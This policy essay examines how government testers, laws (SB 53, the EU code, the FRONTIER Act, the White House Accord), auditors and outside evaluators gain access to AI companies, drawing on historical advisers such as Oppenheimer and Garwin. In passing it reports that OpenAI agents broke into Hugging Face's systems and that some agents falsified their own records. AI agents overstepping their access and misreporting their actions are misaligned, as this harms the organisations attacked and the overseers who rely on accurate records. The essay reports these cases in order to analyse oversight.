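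The AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which ordinary customers cannot do.

Because the institute published how often the models succeeded, outsiders can judge the strength of the evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the rate is probably higher. The institute also disclosed that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error had given the models extra access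 at the start. It has not yet tested other companies' models on this network, so officials cannot tell from the result whether OpenAI is ahead.

Earlier tests did allow a comparison. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The institute took this as a sign that hacking ability was improving in more than one family of models. That would help an official decide whether a rule should cover one company or several.

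Other results stay private or are published in a form that limits their use. In May 2024 the institute published results for five models without naming them. Outside experts learned that the safeguards on all five were easy to defeat, but they could not advise an official about any particular model.

The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, also began as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The centre signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

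CAISSI used to publish some of its work but has since stopped. The published work included a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which CAISSI could do without permission because anyone could download the weights. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing. The centre has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend at least $400 million a year on evaluation and related work.

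Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a news report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

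Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. A finding that goes straight to the White House may affect a decision sooner, but if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone softened it on the way.

Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had urged the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. Without the text, outside experts cannot judge whether companies that follow the framework are doing enough.

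A government tester that publishes its methods and results gives outside experts evidence they could not have collected themselves and a chance to find its mistakes. If it reports only to officials who trust it, it largely replaces those experts, and their advice loses its influence. That may be acceptable if the testers are right, but government bodies with access to secrets also produced the American missile estimates of August 1960, all of which were too high.

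### Who must show what to whom

The table compares four sets of rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Status | What companies show | Who receives it | Do independent experts see private information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework and a report on each new model; serious incidents and summaries of risk from internal use | The public gets the first two, a state office the rest | Not by right |
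| EU code of practice | Voluntary code for meeting binding duties | Safety framework, detailed model reports, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office; the public may get summaries | Yes, evaluators the company appoints, with exceptions |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Similar to California, plus records and systems for auditors | Auditors and the Commerce Department; the public gets redacted reports | Yes, auditors the company hires |
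| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Not yet specified | An external auditor and a board committee | Only the auditor the company hires |

### California and the Hugging Face attack

California's SB 53 applies most strictly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and state in each model report how far they used outside evaluators, though they do not have to use any. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk from companies' internal use of their models, both of which are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents, from which outsiders may learn how many there were but little about any one of them.

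The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" is. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems but hurt no one and did far less than $1 billion in damage.

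The law's remaining category is closer to what happened. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found that some agents had falsified their own records. But the false entries appeared to be small tests, and OpenAI could argue that they did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. On the published facts, the law probably did not require a report, and outsiders learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

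### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell powerful general-purpose models in Europe, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but they still have to comply with the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

A company that signs the code's safety chapter gives the Commission's AI Office its full safety framework and a detailed report on each model that could pose risks across society. It must also appoint independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exception could matter a lot when companies release new versions every few weeks, because each version may be similar to the last even if the tenth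 is very different from the first.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for research, under criteria it publishes, and must not retaliate against those who report findings in good faith. This gives outside experts more than the California law does. But the company still applies the criteria, and most of what the AI Office reads stays confidential. The company publishes a summary of its framework or model reports only if needed to assess or reduce the risks.

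### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill grew out of a broader draft that he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released earlier that summer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July and no later step. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

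The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would place more duties on larger companies, but any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report critical incidents to the Commerce Department, generally within 72 hours. The bill counts loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, although the bill does not define "loss of control". The reports would be confidential, so outside experts would learn of them only through an anonymised annual summary, as in California.

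A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a third party to check every year whether it follows its own safety framework. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but a company could make the audit easier to pass by promising less beyond that minimum.

The largest companies, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would face a stricter requirement. Each would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is partly a value judgement, so two verifiers with the same records might disagree, as NSABB's members did over the bird flu papers.

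These verifiers would have much stronger rights than the evaluators now working inside AI companies. They could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models used only internally. They would send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not remove anything first. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. Apollo, METR and Transluce have no comparable way to prompt a government decision.

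Other outside experts would read a public version of the report. The company could redact trade secrets and several other kinds of information, but it would have to describe and justify the redactions, and the Commerce Department could review any that federal or participating state officials considered too broad. The department could read the unredacted report. The text is less clear about the annual audits. One clause requires the company to send the department a redacted copy, while another requires it to send an unredacted copy of any publication it redacts. Outside experts could also join panels that advise the department on which verifiers to license.

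The bill would override closely related state laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names those of California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill posted on an online forum, objects that it also drops the earlier draft's whistleblower protection. An employee could report an incident to the Commerce Department in confidence but might lose their job for doing so. Verifiers could also lose a useful source as a result.

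### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press.

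The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set deadlines. Each will set up a safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board will aim to review compliance by the same date.

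The companies therefore have four weeks to choose an auditor, and must do so a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired that early could help write better standards. But a company could also pick an auditor it already knows has modest expectations. The White House statement, as Reuters reported it, did not promise that the auditors would publish their findings or give them to the government. If the auditors report only to the companies, the Accord could improve safety without giving officials or outside experts any more information.

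### The case for auditing AI companies

In January 2026, before any of these American proposals, Brundage and colleagues set out what an audit of a leading AI company should involve. Auditors would check the company's safety and security claims against private evidence, including its training processes, how it allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally.

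The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all advanced AI. They say the leading companies should soon aim for the second, at which auditors see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and look more broadly at its risks. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

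An official reading a first-level audit should therefore allow for some chance that the company misled its auditor. Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors often failed to notice when a company had substituted one answer for another, which suggests why the higher levels are difficult.

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Companies in other industries routinely show confidential information to financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and potential buyers under strict conditions. An investor who cannot see a company's ledgers can rely on an accountant who has examined them, and an official could rely on an AI auditor in the same way.

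However, AI systems change much faster than most things auditors examine. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, and they want automated monitoring between full audits.

The comparison also makes AI auditing sound more mature than it is. Accountants have had generations to agree on how to value a factory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, objects that third-party audits and several other requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, since they call for research on the higher levels and worry that audits could become box-ticking. Several of them also work for groups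 that might carry out audits, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so they have a stake in the idea as well as expertise.

### Cost, security and the choice of auditor

The cost of an audit would matter more to small companies than to large ones. Suppose a thorough audit costs $20 million a year. A company that just met the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the audit would add 0.6%. But a company that just met the lower threshold might have revenue of only $17 million a year, less than the audit would cost. Under the bill, such companies need only the annual check against their own framework. For the largest companies, the time of senior engineers and any delay to a release may matter more than the fee.

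Auditors also create a security risk, because a spy or thief could get a company's secrets from them. The FRONTIER Act would let companies restrict what annual auditors copy or write down and require them to work on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. These precautions make an audit harder to check, because an auditor barred from taking notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding later, and a summary may leave out an important detail.

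When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, as well as standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

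Experimental evidence suggests that different rules can make auditors more honest. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the study changed several rules together, it cannot show how much each one contributed. A measurement of chimney smoke is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate.

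The FRONTIER Act would adopt only some of this. It would bar annual auditors from holding a financial interest in the company and forbid payment that depends on the result, but the company would still choose its auditor and could hire another the next year. The bill is stricter with licensed verifiers, who would lose their licence if models they had approved lacked adequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. These powers would be hard to use while few organisations are qualified. If only three verifiers could assess the largest companies, revoking one licence would leave only two.

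## What access costs the adviser

An expert who needs a clearance, a licence or a company badge to see private information can lose that access, and may hold back criticism to keep it. The expert may also have to stay silent about a decision, or study only the questions the holder of the information allows. Even if the expert avoids all this, officials may stop believing someone so close to the holder.

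### Oppenheimer's clearance

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the first atomic bombs. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

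In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower told officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets, and the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December. At a hearing the next spring, the government's lawyer could use secret documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance to read. The three-member panel found him loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June 1954 the commission revoked it by 4 votes to 1, citing defects of character and his past association with communists.

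J. Robert Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire the day after the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, so the commission could have ended his access without passing judgement on him. The physicist Isidor Rabi had made this point at the hearing: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period."

Oppenheimer kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and could still lecture and write. But an official who wanted his opinion on a secret weapon could no longer legally describe the weapon to him, and his work as a government adviser was over. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision to revoke his clearance because the process had been unfair.

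Defenders of the decision could reply that a government must be able to withhold secrets from someone it distrusts, and that Oppenheimer had given it a reason for distrust. He admitted at the hearing that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about an attempt to obtain information for the Soviet Union. Also, not every dissenter lost access. Hans Bethe had publicly opposed the hydrogen bomb and testified for Oppenheimer, yet he kept his clearance and later joined the President's Science Advisory Committee. But by then he had also helped to build the hydrogen bomb.

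The effect on other advisers is impossible to measure, because nobody recorded the warnings they decided not to give. Several sponsors offer some protection, as JASON found when officials elsewhere in the government rescued its contract, but an individual whose clearance is revoked is in a much weaker position.

### Garwin and the supersonic transport

Richard Garwin kept his access but faced a dispute over what it barred him from saying. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic transport, an airliner that would fly faster than sound. In early 1969 Garwin led a confidential review of the project for the White House, and his committee recommended that the government withdraw its support. That September President Nixon decided to continue the project, and he did not publish the report.

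Representative Henry Reuss, a critic of the aircraft, tried to find out what was in the report. On 3 April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote that it "would be unfortunate to leave the impression" that the report was highly critical, and added that the White House would not release it. Primack and von Hippel, in their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, judge that DuBridge evidently meant this description to deceive Reuss.

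That spring Garwin testified to Congress against the supersonic transport. He relied on public information and did not disclose the report. He warned, for example, that one of the planes taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets.

Some officials thought Garwin had betrayed the president's trust. They believed a president would not ask for candid advice if the adviser might campaign against the decision that followed. Garwin also could not entirely separate his testimony from the review. Legislators knew he had led it, so they could guess its conclusion from what he said.

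The case for Garwin was that Congress had to vote on the money, the facts he used were not secret, and a part-time adviser kept a citizen's right to discuss them. The administration had also weakened its claim to confidentiality by describing the report misleadingly. If Garwin had stayed silent, legislators would have had DuBridge's account of the review but not Garwin's, though Garwin had led it.

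Congress ended the project in March 1971, when the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funds. By then, according to *Advice and Dissent*, the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it. Primack and von Hippel say scientists greatly influenced the debate, but Garwin was one of many opponents. Economists doubted that the aircraft would be profitable, and environmental groups campaigned against its noise.

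The report came out too late to affect the vote. The head of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had sued for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. According to ELR's *Freedom of Information Act Exemptions Tightly Construed* (1971), a lower court had ruled that the White House science office was not an "agency" and so did not have to comply. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 13 April, about three weeks after the Senate's decision. The government then released the report, which ended the lawsuit, according to ELR's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971).

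In 1973 Nixon abolished the science office and the President's Science Advisory Committee, on which Garwin had served. Historians commonly cite the members' opposition to missile defence and the supersonic transport as a reason, though Nixon also wanted a smaller White House staff and distrusted academics. Congress restored a science office in 1976. Garwin kept his clearances and advised the government for decades, so if his dissent contributed to the abolition, the harm fell largely on his colleagues and on later presidents.

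This supports the officials who said that public dissent would make presidents less willing to take advice. But an administration that ignores its advisers in private and forbids them to disagree in public gets little from them except the appearance of consulting experts.

### Meta's election studies

Advisers who are free to publish may still have little say over what they study. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to work with 17 academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team.

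The academics had strong protections. They took no pay from Meta, and they registered their hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. The lead academic authors had the final say over each paper's text, and Meta could not block a paper over its findings.

Meta controlled the platforms, the raw data and the staff who ran the analyses. The academics relied on those staff to explain what data the company had.

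Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as an independent rapporteur. When the first results came out in 2023, he wrote in *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and universities, because the academics had "independence by permission".

In one experiment, the researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over about three months, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the studies as further evidence that the company's platforms were not a major cause of political division, though a three-month experiment could not show the effects of a decade of social media.

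In 2024 another group of researchers, led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reported in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so users who kept the normal algorithm received an unusually cautious version of it for part of the time. Meta replied that it had announced the measures publicly. The academics controlled how they compared the two feeds, but Meta could still change one of them.

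Meta's best defence is that the experiments would have been impossible without its cooperation, because no outsider could have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users. Like METR's investigators at OpenAI, the academics got good answers to the questions they studied, but treating those answers as a judgment on the company would be a mistake.

### Evaluators whom officials distrust

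By September 2026, companies and officials were discussing who should check AI companies' safety claims. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the established evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival.

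Some of the ties are personal. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) adds that many safety groups employ former staff of the companies, use the companies' models for free, and take money from funders concerned with existential risk. Sceptics told Axios that METR's links with Anthropic would make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

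METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That answers the objection to the August report. METR has since begun more work at OpenAI, so it may have to explain how it handles the connection.

AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to judge their models. They are probably right, which makes the problem hard to avoid. An evaluator with no ties to the companies may lack the experience to know which records to ask for. A large contractor such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI for its clients, has its own business interests.

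An adviser who wants to stay on good terms with a company might play down a danger, while one who has long expected AI to be catastrophic might exaggerate it. These biases need not cancel out, but an official can give more weight to findings that go against the bias they suspect. An official who fears that METR is alarmist should be reassured by its agreement in August that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's criticism of Anthropic's earlier risk report should count for more with an official who thinks it may be too friendly to the company.

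Officials may have their own motives for distrusting evaluators. Olson notes that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has repeatedly described calls for oversight as an attempt by leading companies to shape regulation for their own benefit. An official who already opposes new rules can use an evaluator's ties to these companies as a reason to ignore its evidence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

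Company employees who help outside experts also take risks. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the attack.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the company did not link the firings to METR or the attack. OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not publicly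 identify the information or say who had received it.

The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and from one another's. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denied sharing any. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email.

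In their joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues say that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information for a press article about OpenAI's Astra model.

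OpenAI says this account is incomplete. It told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each of the three had violated policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

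The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, but outsiders cannot check its account without those details. Wang's case suggests that contact with METR was not the only issue, but Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI objected to how they dealt with outsiders.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the next month. They also worried that colleagues would become afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know which conversations are allowed have a reason to avoid them all.

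A company can fairly respond that it will admit fewer outsiders if it cannot trust its own staff to follow the rules on sensitive information. This concern supports written rules, which the researchers also requested.

### Better informed, less free, less believed

In the example of the 1,000 technologies, these drawbacks can offset the benefit of access. An outside expert without access to the data is right 80% of the time, and one with access is right 95% of the time. Suppose each advises alone, the official acts on every warning, and the expert with access withholds some warnings to remain welcome.

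| Adviser | Dangerous technologies restricted, out of 300 | False alarms, out of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| No access, speaks freely | 240 | 140 |
| Access, speaks freely | 285 | 35 |
| Access, withholds 20% of warnings | 228 | 28 |
| Access, withholds 40% of warnings | 171 | 21 |

An expert who withholds more than about 16% of warnings lets more dangerous technologies through than one who never saw the data. Access still greatly reduces false alarms, so an official who worries mainly about needless restrictions might prefer the expert who has access but withholds some warnings. A warning the official disbelieves has the same effect as one the expert withholds. If the expert withholds 20% of warnings and the official disbelieves a quarter of the rest, only 171 dangerous technologies face restrictions.

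Several conditions of access can reduce the loss, though none removes it. A fixed term, such as Apollo's at OpenAI, lets evaluators criticise a company without immediately losing access. The pressure to hold back criticism returns when the evaluator hopes for a renewal, as Transluce may before the larger assessment it plans with OpenAI in 2027. A longer term would help, as would having someone other than the company decide on renewal.

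Using several evaluators makes it less likely that a serious problem will go unreported. If each of three evaluators had a 30% chance of keeping quiet about it, and they decided independently, the chance that all three would keep quiet would be 2.7%. The real figure would be higher, because evaluators who depend on the same company and come from the same small community are not fully independent. Choosing people with different loyalties also helps with trust. The National Research Council did this when it put Martin Hellman and a former NSA deputy director on the same committee.

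METR and JASON's members both have outside income, which removes the most obvious reason to please whoever holds the information. But critics of METR also object to its donors, so a mixture of funders, or a central fund like the one in the Gujarat experiment, might convince more people of an adviser's independence than a single charity could.

An adviser's right to dissent in public works best when both sides agree on its limits in advance. The adviser could promise to protect specified facts but remain free to say whether they support the decision and to argue from public information. Garwin roughly followed this rule, but without an agreement, so officials could call him disloyal. A written agreement would have made that charge harder to sustain, though Nixon could still have abolished the committee.
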